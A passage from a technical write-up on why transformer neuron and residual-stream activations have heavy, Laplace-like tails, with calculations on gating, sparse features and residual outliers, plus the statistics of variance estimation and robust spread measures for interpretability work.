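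A rougher argument shows where the exponential tail comes from. A large value x can be an extreme draw from a narrow Gaussian or a moderate draw from a wide one. The probability of drawing variance v and then value x behaves like exp(−x²/2v − v/m), and the exponent is largest at v = bx, where it equals −x/b. So values twice as large typically come from tokens with twice the variance, and the probability falls exponentially in x rather than in x².

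If V instead follows an inverse gamma distribution, the result is Student's t, and if V has an upper limit, the far tail is Gaussian. Any variation in V raises the kurtosis above 3, so scale mixing easily explains tails heavier than a Gaussian's. Explaining a Laplace distribution also requires assuming that V is close to exponential, and none of the proposals below justifies that assumption.

The length of the residual-stream vector varies between tokens. Layer normalisation removes most of this variation before the vector enters an MLP or attention block. This could be why the residual stream looks logistic in the 2024 fits while the inputs to Llama's blocks look Gaussian. Fitting the same curves just before and just after a normalisation layer would test this explanation.

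In attention neurons, the scale also depends on how widely the head spreads its attention. If the vectors being averaged are independent and have equal variance, the variance of their average is proportional to the sum of the squared attention weights. This sum is 1 for a head that attends to a single token and 1/n for one that attends equally to n tokens. Position alone can therefore produce heavy tails, even without training. In a model that reads left to right, the token at position n can attend to n tokens, so the variance can differ between positions. With equal attention, independent zero-mean Gaussian values and a context of 1,024 tokens, an attention neuron would have a kurtosis of about 90. This number is only an illustration, because real values are correlated between tokens and real heads are selective.

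*Infinite attention* (2020) reaches a related theoretical result for untrained attention layers. As a layer grows infinitely wide, the outputs of a single attention head become a scale mixture if the layer divides its attention scores by √d, as transformers normally do. Dividing by d instead makes the outputs Gaussian. Simulations in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (2025) show why. Scores divided by the width, d, collapse to zero, so attention stops varying, while scores divided by √d stay random. In the same simulations, a layer of width 256 closely matched the infinite-width prediction, both with 1 head and with 256.

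These theorems fix the input and draw the weights at random, so they describe many random networks, whereas a per-neuron histogram shows one network on many tokens. Trained models do have a mechanism that varies the scale from token to token. Gurnee and colleagues found MLP neurons that control how strongly an attention head attends to the first token of the text. More attention to that token shrinks the head's output, effectively switching the head off. Tokens on which the head is off would add to the peak at zero, and the others would fill the tails.

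Heavy tails could also come from mixing different kinds of text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* measured hidden-state coordinates in Llama-3.2-3B separately for each label in five datasets, such as positive and negative film reviews or four categories of news. Within a label, kurtosis averaged between 3.2 and 4.0, depending on the dataset. Mixing labels could explain heavier tails only if the same coordinates had clearly higher kurtosis with the labels combined, so that comparison is needed.

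The paper also reports that at least 91% of neurons in every dataset pass a test of approximate normality. The test allows a gap of up to 0.1 between the data's cumulative distribution and a Gaussian's. A Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance differs from the Gaussian by at most about 0.06, so it would pass too.

In the most active neurons, moreover, the labels differed mainly in their means, which does not produce a sharp peak. A mixture of two equally common Gaussians with different means and the same width has a kurtosis below 3. Differences in the mean lengthen the tails only when one of the groups is rare.

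### Random weights times random inputs

Liu and colleagues mention a theorem that might be relevant to their Laplace-like histograms. The product of a random Gaussian matrix and an independent Gaussian vector follows a "generalized Laplace" distribution. Language model weights are typically Gaussian, but they add that weights and activations are clearly not independent in practice.

The theorem is correct, but the name suggests more than it delivers. Multiply two independent standard Gaussians. The product has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth moment of 3 × 3 = 9, so its excess kurtosis is 6. Now add k such products. By the formula for sums,

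excess kurtosis = 6/k

| Number of products k | Kurtosis | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | Sharper peak and heavier tails than a Laplace |
| 2 | 6 | Exactly a Laplace |
| 5 | 4.2 | Same kurtosis as a logistic |
| 100 | 3.06 | Nearly Gaussian |
| 4,096 | 3.0015 | Gaussian for practical purposes |

The case k = 2 is a scale mixture of Gaussians. If z₁ and z₂ are held fixed, z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ is Gaussian with variance z₁² + z₂². This variance follows an exponential distribution because it is the sum of two squared standard Gaussians. For larger k, the variance is a sum of k squares, which varies less relative to its mean as k grows. Mattei (2017) proves in *Multiplying a Gaussian Matrix by a Gaussian Vector* that the sum of k products follows a generalized Laplace distribution with shape parameter k/2, which is the ordinary Laplace when k = 2. The attention and MLP blocks of Llama-3-8B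 read vectors of 4,096 numbers, which corresponds to a shape of 2,048.

Besides the problem of width, the theorem assumes random weights, but a trained neuron's weights are fixed. If its inputs are jointly Gaussian, w·x is exactly Gaussian whatever the weights are. Treating the weights as random makes sense only for a pool of many neurons. Even there, the theorem's heavy tails come from differences in the length of the input vector, and normalisation removes most of those differences.

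There is also direct evidence against this explanation. An attention query is a weight matrix times a block's input, just as in the theorem, and Devoto and colleagues found that queries in three recent models were roughly Gaussian. So the Laplace-like values do not seem to come from multiplying Gaussian inputs by a weight matrix. Liu and colleagues also suggest that attention may have similar properties, because it acts like a data-dependent matrix. This is more promising, because attention neurons and gated MLP neurons both involve a product of two quantities that change from token to token.

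### Gates

For a gated neuron, the effect of such a product is easy to calculate. Replace the smooth gate with a ReLU, so that

a = ReLU(g)·u

and let g and u be independent standard Gaussians. Half the time g is negative and a is exactly zero. Because u is symmetric, the mean of a is also zero. The second and fourth moments are

average of a² = ½ × 1 = ½

average of a⁴ = (½ × 3) × 3 = 4.5

so the kurtosis is 4.5 / (½)² = 18, three times that of a Laplace. The model has no rare features, no mixture of contexts and no unusual weights. It contains only two Gaussians and a gate.

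The non-zero half of the values follows the distribution of a product of two Gaussians, which belongs to the variance-gamma family, as does the Laplace (*The distribution of the product of independent variance-gamma random variables*, 2024). Its density is K₀(|a|)/π, where K₀ is a modified Bessel function, and for large |a| it behaves like exp(−|a|)/√|a|. The tail is exponential because a large product most likely comes from two factors that each have size √|a|, and the probability of this behaves like exp(−|a|/2) × exp(−|a|/2). On a log plot the slope is −1.23 at a = 2, almost three standard deviations from zero, and −1.10 at a = 5, about seven standard deviations out, so the tails look almost straight over the range that a histogram covers.

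With a GELU or SiLU gate, the exact zeros become small values and the kurtosis rises to about 22. The position of the gate matters much more. If g has a mean other than zero, the kurtosis of the ReLU version changes as follows:

| Mean of g, in standard deviations | Share of tokens with the gate open | Kurtosis of the neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 |
| 1 | 84% | 8.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 18 |
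| −1 | 16% | 71 |
| −2 | 2.3% | 579 |

In this model, a neuron has the Laplace kurtosis of 6 only when its gate is open on about 94% of tokens. If the gate is closed on half of tokens or more, the kurtosis is at least 18. But if Llama's pooled MLP neurons really follow a Laplace distribution, individual neurons must have an average kurtosis of 6 or less. Either most gates in Llama are open on most tokens, or the pooled histograms differ from a Laplace distribution in ways that are missed when the fit is judged by eye, such as a narrower spike at zero and longer tails. Computing each neuron's kurtosis and the mean and spread of its gate input would show which is true.

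g and u are plausibly, but not certainly, independent. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that the gate weights and up-projection weights of a trained neuron are approximately orthogonal. This would make g and u uncorrelated if the inputs varied equally in all directions, but real inputs do not. A correlation would make the tails unequal. If g and u are Gaussian with correlation ρ, the positive tail decays like exp(−a/(1 + ρ)) and the negative tail like exp(−|a|/(1 − ρ)). At ρ = 0.5, the negative tail decays three times as fast as the positive one. Since ρ is easy to measure, we can use it to predict how unequal each neuron's tails should be.

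Gating can't explain heavy tails in models without gates, and the activation function alone has a milder effect. Ji and colleagues calculate an excess kurtosis of 3.08 for a standard Gaussian passed through GELU, but only one tail is long, as with ReLU.

### Sparse features and a resting value

The mechanisms so far say nothing about what a neuron responds to. The default-value model that Pochinkov and colleagues propose starts from there. In it, a neuron moves away from its default in proportion to the features it picks up:

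a = c + e + f₁h₁ + f₂h₂ + …

where c is the default value, e is a small amount of noise, fᵢ is the neuron's sensitivity to feature i, and hᵢ is the strength of that feature, which is zero on most tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues use the model to predict that removing a neuron does the least damage if its replacement value is c.

Activations peak at zero because most tokens contain none of the features relevant to a given neuron. The few tokens that do contain one produce the heavy tail. Suppose a neuron's activation has a variance of 1 on 99% of tokens and 100 on the 1% that contain a relevant feature. If both groups are Gaussian with mean zero, the overall kurtosis is about 77.

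The model produces exponential tails, which look straight on a log plot, only if the feature strengths are themselves roughly exponentially distributed or many features of graded strength and frequency overlap. Either is possible for natural text, but it is an added assumption. In the example, a log plot would show a narrow parabola on top of a wide one, with a bend where they meet. A single feature that always has the same strength would produce a separate bump. The model doesn't fix the default value at zero, so it can also describe a neuron whose activations peak elsewhere. It fits a neuron with two peaks less well, unless the second peak comes from a common feature with a nearly constant strength.

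The sparse-feature model, unlike the gating calculation, predicts that the inputs producing a neuron's extreme values have something in common. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some support for this in gated neurons. At their highest activations, the neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. Over a wider range of activations, they were noticeably harder to interpret, and the examples seemed to form several separate groups.

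Gating could still be the source of the tail, because we would expect interpretable extremes under either explanation. Shabalin and Piotrowski also show that a strongly active gated neuron is selective for a single input direction, which is the sum of its up-projection and gate weights for positive activations and the difference between them for negative ones. Even with purely Gaussian inputs, the tokens in one tail would therefore lie close to one direction, and tokens with similar vectors often have similar meanings.

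Pre-activations in ungated models are a cleaner test, because no gate or activation function has yet changed the shape of their distribution. Sparse features would give this distribution a long tail and high skew, which Gurnee and colleagues found mainly in the universal neurons. In the other neurons, either no single sparse feature dominates or so many overlap that their sum looks Gaussian.

### Depth and the residual stream

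None of this explains why a few coordinates of the residual stream become so much larger than the rest. Ji and colleagues attribute the heavy tails there to the residual connection, which adds each block's output to the stream rather than replacing the stream with it. They study quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits and works badly when a few values are huge.

Their argument compares two kinds of layer. A layer without a residual connection replaces its input with a new mixture of all d coordinates. If the mixing is dense, meaning that no coordinate has an especially large weight, the formula for sums applies and excess kurtosis falls by a factor of about d. A nonlinearity such as GELU adds some excess kurtosis in every layer, but the next mixing step removes nearly all of it. A layer with a residual connection instead computes

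y = x + Wφ(x)

where φ is the activation function and W is a random Gaussian matrix. The old coordinate x passes through unmixed, so its excess kurtosis does not shrink by a factor of d.

Ji and colleagues conclude that residual connections preserve non-Gaussian values and can amplify them. Their formula supports only a weaker statement. For a wide layer it reduces to

excess kurtosis of y = γ / (1 + m)²

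where γ is the excess kurtosis of x and m is the average of φ(x)². With GELU and inputs of unit variance that are close to Gaussian, m is about 0.43, so each layer roughly halves the excess kurtosis. That is far slower than division by 768, the width of the models they trained, but it is still shrinkage. Any growth has to come from something the proof leaves out. It treats the coordinates as independent and the weights as random, and it ignores the possibility that a trained model writes large values to the same few coordinates in layer after layer.

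The effect is still large in trained models. Ji and colleagues trained 24-layer language models with about 194 million parameters on roughly 13 billion tokens. With residual connections and AdamW, a common variant of Adam, the excess kurtosis at the end of training was 73,998 in layer 8, 40,527 in layer 16 and 553 in layer 22. It was 0.26 in layer 16 of a model without residual connections, but that model also had a different initialisation, a modified attention function and a different optimiser, KL Shampoo, which adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. A model with residual connections and KL Shampoo had lower kurtosis than the AdamW model, but its activations were still clearly non-Gaussian. It averaged 45.2% on eight reasoning benchmarks, against 43.5% for the model without residual connections, so a transformer can perform almost as well without the heavy tails.

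Steady accumulation with depth does not explain two details of these numbers. The kurtosis fell between layer 8 and layer 22, whereas accumulation would make it rise. And 73,998 is too high to come from one coordinate that is large on every token, because in a pool of 768 coordinates that would produce a kurtosis of at most about 770. A value this high would require something like one coordinate that is enormous on one token in a hundred, a pattern known as massive activations.

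Other experiments suggest that residual connections are not enough to cause outliers. The model that Elhage and colleagues trained with separate rotations kept its residual connections but had almost no heavy tails. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues also kept the residual connections, but removed the normalisation layers, reduced the size of each block's contribution and added a separate control to keep attention from becoming too concentrated. In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, these changes kept their measure of outliers at about 20 or below, up to 10,000 times lower than in the standard design, and the model predicted text equally well.

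He et al. also found that optimisers that do not rescale each weight separately produce fewer outliers, which supports Elhage et al.'s suggestion that Adam is responsible for them. Residual connections give every layer access to the same coordinates, so an optimiser like Adam, which rescales each weight separately, could lead many layers to use the same few. This would explain most of these results, including the success of separate rotations, but no single experiment has tested the whole explanation.

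He and colleagues measure how much coordinates differ in size. They compute the root mean square of each coordinate over tokens, then divide the average fourth power of these values by the square of their average second power. The result is 1 when all coordinates have the same size and equals the number of coordinates when all but one are zero. If every coordinate were Gaussian over tokens with mean zero, the kurtosis of the pooled activations would be three times this measure, so a value of 2 would give a kurtosis of 6, the same as a Laplace distribution.

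### Telling the explanations apart

Three comparisons separate most of these mechanisms. The table gives the places where each one should produce heavy tails.

| Mechanism | In an untrained model? | Before the activation function? | In a model without gates? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scale that varies between tokens | Yes, in attention neurons | Only if normalisation leaves some variation | Yes |
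| Gate times up-projection | Yes | No | No |
| Sparse features | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large values written repeatedly to the same residual coordinates | No | In the residual stream | Yes |

In the residual stream of models with 130 million parameters, He and colleagues found that their outlier measure peaked during training at over four orders of magnitude above its level before training. The measure can't exceed 768 in models of that width, so the ratio presumably refers to the excess over the minimum of 1. The outliers therefore result from training, and random weights alone can't explain them.

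The work described here includes no comparable result for gated neurons. According to the gating calculation, each neuron in an untrained model should have a kurtosis between about 9 and 22, depending on the spread of g. The kurtosis is about 9 when g is always small, because SiLU and GELU are then almost linear and the neuron is almost a product of two Gaussians. A kurtosis near 3 in untrained gated neurons would mean the calculation contains a basic error.

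The evidence from before and after the activation function comes from different models. The Gaussian pre-activations in ungated models and the two long tails of the gated Gemma neuron match what we would expect from gating, but the models also differ in size, age and training data. Comparing a gated and an ungated model trained on the same text would remove those differences.

A shuffling experiment could test whether gating or sparse features explain the heavy tails within a single trained model. One would record a neuron's gate value g and up-projection u on many tokens, pair each g with the u from another random token, and recompute the activations. Shuffling preserves the separate distributions of g and u but removes any tendency for them to be large on the same tokens. If the tails stayed as heavy, that tendency would not be needed to explain them, and if g and u were also close to Gaussian,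 gating alone would be enough. If the tails became much lighter, the neuron's extreme values would depend on inputs that drive both g and u at once, such as those containing a feature the neuron has learned to detect.

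## Mathematics: how Laplace and Gaussian summary statistics differ

Two neurons can have the same variance but very different typical and extreme values. The table compares four distributions, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The Student's t has three degrees of freedom, which is within the range of the 2024 fits to Pythia's residual stream.

| | Gaussian | Logistic | Laplace | Student's t (ν = 3) |
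| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute value | 0.798 | 0.764 | 0.707 | 0.637 |
| Median absolute value | 0.674 | 0.606 | 0.490 | 0.442 |
| Kurtosis | 3 | 4.2 | 6 | Infinite |
| Values beyond 1 standard deviation | 32% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Values beyond 3 standard deviations | 0.27% | 0.86% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Values beyond 5 standard deviations | 0.00006% | 0.023% | 0.085% | 0.32% |
| Share of variance from the largest 1% of values | 8.4% | 12% | 16% | 36% |

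A Laplace neuron is usually closer to zero than a Gaussian neuron of the same variance, and it has fewer values beyond one standard deviation. Beyond about 1.7 standard deviations, it has more. It has about five times as many values beyond three standard deviations and about 1,500 times as many beyond five.

Counting values beyond three standard deviations would not distinguish the Laplace from this Student's t, since the fraction is about 1.4% for both, but the fractions differ further out. The kurtosis of Student's t is 3 + 6/(ν − 4) for ν > 4, infinite for 2 < ν ≤ 4, and undefined for ν ≤ 2.

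### Where the numbers come from

If x follows a Laplace distribution centred at zero, |x| follows an exponential distribution with mean b. The variance is 2b², so a variance of 1 requires b = 1/√2, and the probability of exceeding t in either direction is

P(|x| > t) = exp(−√2·t)

For a Laplace distribution with mean 0, variance 1 and scale b = 1/√2, the probability that |x| exceeds t is e^(−√2·t), which is 1.4% at t = 3 and 8.5 in 10,000 at t = 5. This probability is ½ at t = ln 2/√2 = 0.490, which is the median absolute value. The average of |x|ⁿ is n!·bⁿ, so the mean absolute value is b = 0.707 and the average of x⁴ is 24/4 = 6. Because the variance is 1, the kurtosis is also 6.

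For the Gaussian, the mean absolute value is

2/√(2π) × ∫₀^∞ x·exp(−x²/2) dx = √(2/π) = 0.798

because the integral equals 1. Integration by parts shows that the average of x⁴ is three times the average of x², so the kurtosis is 3. The median and the tail probabilities have no such simple formula and come from tables of the normal distribution. The probability of passing five standard deviations is about 6 in 10 million.

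*Prox* gives formulas for the last row of the table. Let q be the fraction of values kept, starting with the largest in absolute value. Integrating x² beyond the corresponding cut-off and dividing by the variance gives

Laplace: share = (q/2)(L² + 2L + 2), where L = ln(1/q)

Gaussian: share = q + 2zφ(z)

where z is the Gaussian cut-off and φ is the standard Gaussian density. For q = 0.01, the results are 16.2% and 8.4%. For q = 0.3, they are 87.9% and 78.3%.

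*Prox* uses the Laplace formula to help explain why a model can skip its smaller MLP activations. Its pooled histograms show the same contrast between MLP inputs and neurons in Qwen3-8B as in Llama-3-8B. *Prox* adds that these shares do not determine the error in the block's output, because each neuron's value multiplies a different set of output weights.

### How many tokens a variance needs

A variance computed from a sample of tokens is an estimate, and heavy tails make it noisier. The estimate is essentially an average of n squared deviations. If x has mean zero, variance σ² and kurtosis κ, then x² has a mean of σ² and a variance of

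average of x⁴ − σ⁴ = (κ − 1)σ⁴

Averaging n independent values divides this by n, so

variance of the estimated variance ≈ (κ − 1)σ⁴/n

Benhamou (2018), in *A few properties of sample variance*, derives the exact expression, which is almost identical for thousands of tokens. As a fraction of the true variance, the standard error is √((κ − 1)/n). The number of independent tokens needed for a standard error of 1% is therefore 10,000 × (κ − 1):

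| Type of neuron | Kurtosis | Independent tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian | 3 | 20,000 |
| Logistic | 4.2 | 32,000 |
| Laplace | 6 | 50,000 |
| Gated, with the gate open on 50% of tokens | 18 | 170,000 |
| Gated, with the gate open on 2.3% of tokens | 579 | 5.8 million |

The last two rows use the gating calculation with a ReLU gate. A Laplace neuron needs 2.5 times as many tokens as a Gaussian one, which is a modest increase when a researcher can easily record a million. A neuron that is rarely active can need hundreds of times as many.

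The formula requires the kurtosis, which is harder to estimate than the variance because its error depends on the average of x⁸. In large samples, the standard error of the kurtosis is about √(24/n) for a Gaussian and √(1188/n) for a Laplace. Estimating a Laplace neuron's kurtosis to within 1% takes about 330,000 independent tokens, more than six times as many as estimating its variance.

A sample's kurtosis can't exceed the sample size n, so it is finite even when the distribution's kurtosis is infinite. If a sample misses a neuron's rare large values, the estimated variance and kurtosis will both be too low. The standard error calculated from them will also be too small, so the variance estimate will look more precise than it is.

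### Neighbouring tokens

Tokens from the same text are not independent, and one resulting problem is bias in the sample variance. Benhamou works out the case in which each value equals ρ times the previous value plus fresh noise. With ρ = 0.9, the sample variance of 100 consecutive values is on average about 16% too low, because the sample mean drifts with the values. Over 10,000 values, the bias falls to about 0.2%.

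The other problem is extra noise, which a long sample reduces but does not remove. If the values in this process are Gaussian, squared values k tokens apart have a correlation of ρ²ᵏ, and n tokens are worth only

n(1 − ρ²)/(1 + ρ²)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.9, 10,000 tokens are worth about 1,050. Correlation this strong costs a factor of 9.5, far more than the factor of 2.5 for a Laplace shape.

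Correlations in real models last longer than they do in this simple process. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured them in two Gemma 2 models, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They centred and rescaled each layer's activation vectors, then took the average dot product between vectors a given number of tokens apart. This average decayed slowly with distance, and its sum over all distances was larger in deeper layers, where features also tended to stay active over longer runs of tokens.

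Part of the correlation did not decay, because each text has its own average activation. When Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the tokens within each text, only this part remained. *Priors in Time* (2025) reports that the preceding 500 tokens explain up to 80% of an activation vector's variance, and that the statistics of activations change with position in the text. A variance computed from short passages may therefore differ from one computed from long documents, no matter how many passages the sample contains.

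Both studies measure whole activation vectors rather than single neurons, and correlate values rather than squared values, so neither gives the effective sample size for a single neuron's variance. Even a weak correlation across a text can make that size much smaller. If the squared values of any two tokens in the same text have correlation r, and each text has m tokens, then n tokens are equivalent to n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 1,000 tokens per text and r = 0.01, a million tokens are equivalent to about 91,000. Using more texts, with fewer tokens from each, reduces this loss. Resampling whole texts and measuring how much the variance changes gives a realistic standard error.

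### The case for variance

Variance and mean absolute value rank neurons in the same order if all the neurons follow a Laplace distribution centred at zero, or share any other shape and centre. Each neuron's values are then c + sZ, where c is the shared centre, Z has the same distribution for every neuron, and s is the neuron's scale. Every measure of spread that doubles when the deviations double is proportional to s, and variance is proportional to s², so they all give the same order.

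The ranking of neurons by spread also changes little when their distributions differ slightly in shape. For distributions centred at zero, the mean absolute value is 0.798 standard deviations for a Gaussian and 0.707 for a Laplace. In a layer containing only these two shapes, the standard deviation and the mean absolute value could rank two neurons differently only if the neurons' standard deviations differed by less than 13%.

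For ranking neurons, whether some are active on far fewer tokens than others matters much more than whether most are Gaussian or Laplace. In the gating calculation, the mean absolute value is 0.45 standard deviations for a neuron whose gate is open on half of tokens, but only 0.09 for one whose gate is open on 2.3%. Mean absolute value and standard deviation can therefore rank two such neurons in opposite orders even when their standard deviations differ by a factor of almost five.

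Another advantage of variance applies whatever the shapes. Much of what a transformer does with its neurons is to add them up with fixed weights, as in

y = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Such a weighted sum is called a linear readout. Each coordinate of an MLP's output is one, and so is the score from a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on activations. Its variance is

variance of y = sum over all i and j of wᵢwⱼ·cov(aᵢ, aⱼ)

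where the covariance cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) is the average product of the two neurons' deviations from their means, and cov(aᵢ, aᵢ) is the variance of neuron i. Nothing else about the distributions enters the formula. Gaussian and Laplace neurons with the same covariances give readouts with the same variance.

Adding the activations of two independent neurons with the same zero-centred distribution doubles the variance, whether that distribution is Gaussian or Laplace. The mean absolute value grows by a factor that depends on the distribution, 1.41 for Gaussian neurons and 1.5 for Laplace neurons.

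Replacing a neuron's activation with its mean produces a mean squared change in the MLP's output equal to the activation's variance times the squared length of the neuron's output weight vector. Ranking neurons by variance alone ignores the output weights, which is a separate error from assuming the wrong distribution shape.

A readout that combines many neurons may be close to Gaussian even if the individual neurons are not. For example, an equally weighted sum of 100 independent Laplace neurons with the same variance has a kurtosis of 3.03, compared with 3 for a Gaussian, so its mean and variance describe it almost completely. The approximation would be worse if a few neurons dominated the sum or if the neurons were dependent.

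### When variance misleads

Variance is misleading when neurons' activation distributions differ in shape, when a threshold is based on Gaussian tails, or when only a few samples determine the estimate. Two made-up neurons illustrate all three problems. Neuron A's activations are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Neuron B detects a feature present on 1% of tokens. Its activations are Gaussian with mean 0 both on those tokens and on all others, but the standard deviation is 9.95 on the former and 0.1 on the latter. Its overall variance is also 1.

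Suppose a researcher wants to remove one of the two neurons by setting it to zero. On each token, this changes the neuron's value by |x|. The table shows the average damage under four assumptions about how the rest of the model responds:

| Damage on each token | Neuron A | Neuron B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x² | 1 | 1 |
| \|x\| | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| x², up to a maximum of 1 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| x⁴ | 3 | 294 |

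The neurons are equally important only if damage grows with the square of the change. If damage levels off, removing A is much worse, because B's large values affect so few tokens. If small changes do little damage but large ones do a lot, removing B is worse. The researcher can't tell from variance which assumption is right, and has to measure the model's loss. Real neurons' activation distributions can also differ in shape, as they do between the universal neurons in GPT-2 and the rest.

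Thresholds cause trouble more often. If we know the variance but not the shape of the distribution, we can conclude only that at most 1/k² of values lie k or more standard deviations from the mean, which is 11% for k = 3 and 4% for k = 5. The much smaller percentages that people associate with "three sigma" and "five sigma" assume a Gaussian. Neuron A's activation is more than five standard deviations from its mean on about one token in 1.7 million, and neuron B's on about one in 160.

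The error is also large for Laplace neurons. Each MLP layer of Llama-3-8B has 14,336 neurons. If all of them were Gaussian, about one value every 120 tokens would be more than five standard deviations from the mean. If all of them were Laplace, about 12 values on every token would be, and none of these would be unusual for its neuron. To flag one value in a million, the cut-off must be 4.9 standard deviations for a Gaussian and 9.8 for a Laplace. Measuring distance in median absolute deviations does not solve this, since the right multiple still depends on the shape of the distribution.

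If the shapes that Liu and colleagues observed are typical, a larger share of activations would also exceed the same cut-off in standard deviations inside a block than at its entrance. One way to avoid this is to set the cut-off from the data, for example at the 99.9th percentile of a neuron's activations.

Some cut-offs in standard deviations do not assume a Gaussian distribution. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* searches for directions that act strongly on a few words. After finding one, it masks the words whose scores lie more than k standard deviations from the mean, so that the next search finds a different direction. For a vocabulary of 128,000 entries and k = 5, this would mask about 109 words if the scores followed a Laplace distribution and usually none if they were Gaussian. The method does not require this number in advance, because the aim is to remove whichever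 words stand out.

A calculation can also depend on Gaussian tails without using a threshold. The method of Devoto and colleagues needs the average of exp(x), where x is an attention score. If x has mean 0 and variance 1, this average is 1.65 for a Gaussian and 2 for a Laplace. If the variance is 2, the average is 2.72 for a Gaussian and infinite for a Laplace. Real scores are bounded, so the average of exp(x) would be finite, but with Laplace-like tails it would depend mostly on the largest scores. The Gaussian assumption is more plausible here than for MLP neurons, because each score is a sum over many roughly Gaussian query coordinates.

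Finally, a few tokens can determine the variance estimate. With 1,000 independent tokens, the standard error of this estimate is 4.5% for neuron A and 54% for neuron B. With 100 tokens, there is a 37% chance that none contains B's feature. B's estimated variance would then be about 0.01, a hundred times too low, and B would seem safer to remove than A.

For a neuron that is almost always zero and has roughly the same value whenever it is active, the relative standard error is about 1/√k, where k is the number of active tokens in the sample. Reaching 1% takes about 10,000 active tokens, however large the sample is. If these tokens all come from a handful of documents, the error is larger, so the number of separate texts that activate the neuron is also worth reporting.

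## Mathematics: robust measures of centre and spread

Some measures of spread depend less on the largest values than variance does. Statisticians compare them by breakdown point and efficiency. The breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that, if replaced with bad values, can make the result meaningless. Efficiency compares an estimator's sampling noise with that of the best possible estimator, so one that is 50% efficient needs twice as many independent values to reach the same precision.

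The standard deviation has a breakdown point of 0, since a single value can make it arbitrarily large. *Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw, 2019) gives the example of ten incomes on a logarithmic scale. Nine lie between 9.5 and 10.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.27. The tenth is 15.21, and including it raises the standard deviation to 1.68. The tenth value is then only 2.8 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags values more than three standard deviations away would miss it. In a sample of ten, this rule can never flag a value, because none can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

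### Six alternatives to the standard deviation

The mean absolute value is the average distance from zero:

mean absolute value = (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|) / n

It grows in proportion to an extreme value rather than to its square, but a single value can still make it arbitrarily large.

The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles:

IQR = Q₃ − Q₁

Its breakdown point is 25%, because bad values that fill the top quarter of the data can move Q₃ anywhere. The median absolute deviation uses the median twice:

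MAD = median of |xᵢ − median(x)|

For a symmetric distribution, the MAD is half the IQR. However, the MAD has a higher breakdown point of 50%, the highest possible for any measure of spread that scales with the data.

A trimmed standard deviation is the standard deviation of the values left after removing a fixed share of the values at each end. Its breakdown point equals the share removed at each end.

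Peter Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux introduced two more measures in 1993, both based on distances between pairs of values, so that neither needs a centre:

Sn = 1.1926 × medianᵢ (medianⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ|)

Qn = 2.219 × first quartile of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all pairs

To compute Sn, one finds each value's median distance from the others and then takes the median of those distances. The scaling constants make both measures equal to the standard deviation when the data are Gaussian.

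| Measure | Breakdown point | Efficiency, Gaussian | Efficiency, Laplace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 100% | 80% |
| Mean absolute value | 0 | 88% | 100% |
| Trimmed standard deviation (5% at each end) | 5% | 78% | 86% |
| Interquartile range | 25% | 37% | 48% |
| MAD | 50% | 37% | 48% |
| Sn | 50% | 58% | 68% |
| Qn | 50% | 82% | 81% |

Rousseeuw lists several of the Gaussian efficiencies, and Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*, derive the Laplace efficiencies for the standard deviation, mean absolute value and interquartile range. The other Laplace efficiencies follow from the usual large-sample formula, which averages the squared effect of adding a single value.

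MAD is the best-known robust measure of spread, but Qn is much less noisy and has the same breakdown point. On a Laplace neuron, Qn is about as efficient as the standard deviation. With a million tokens from many texts, even MAD is precise enough for most purposes, so which aspect of the spread a measure describes matters more than its precision.

The 88% in the table is a weak reason to keep the standard deviation for neurons that look Gaussian, because the standard deviation loses its advantage with very little contamination. Gerstenberger and Vogel calculate that if 0.175% of the values come from a Gaussian three times as wide, the mean absolute deviation from the median is already as efficient. They prefer Gini's mean difference, the average distance between two values, which is 98% efficient for a Gaussian and 96% for a Laplace, although its breakdown point is also 0.

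### Mean absolute value and the Laplace scale

For a Laplace distribution centred at zero, the mean absolute value is the maximum-likelihood estimate of the scale b, meaning the value of b that makes the observed data most probable. The density of one value is exp(−|x|/b)/(2b), so the logarithm of the probability density of n independent values is

−n·ln(2b) − (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)/b

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

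−n/b + (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)/b² = 0

and therefore b = (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)/n. The same steps for a Gaussian centred at zero give the root mean square.

The 80% efficiency of the standard deviation follows from the Laplace distribution's kurtosis, κ = 6. An estimated variance has a relative sampling variance of (κ − 1)/n. Taking the square root halves small relative errors, so the relative sampling variance of the standard deviation is a quarter of that, or 1.25/n. The absolute values have mean b and variance b², so their average has a relative sampling variance of 1/n, which is 0.8 times as large. A researcher who estimates the scale of a Laplace neuron from the standard deviation therefore needs only 25% more independent tokens to match the precision of the mean absolute value.

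### Mean, median and mode

The mean minimises the average squared distance to the data, and the median minimises the average absolute distance. The mode is the most common value, or the highest point of the density. All three coincide for a symmetric distribution with one peak, including the Gaussian, logistic and Laplace, but the mean and median estimate that shared centre with different precision. For a Gaussian, the median is 64% as efficient as the mean. For a Laplace, the median is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and the mean needs twice as many values to reach the same precision.

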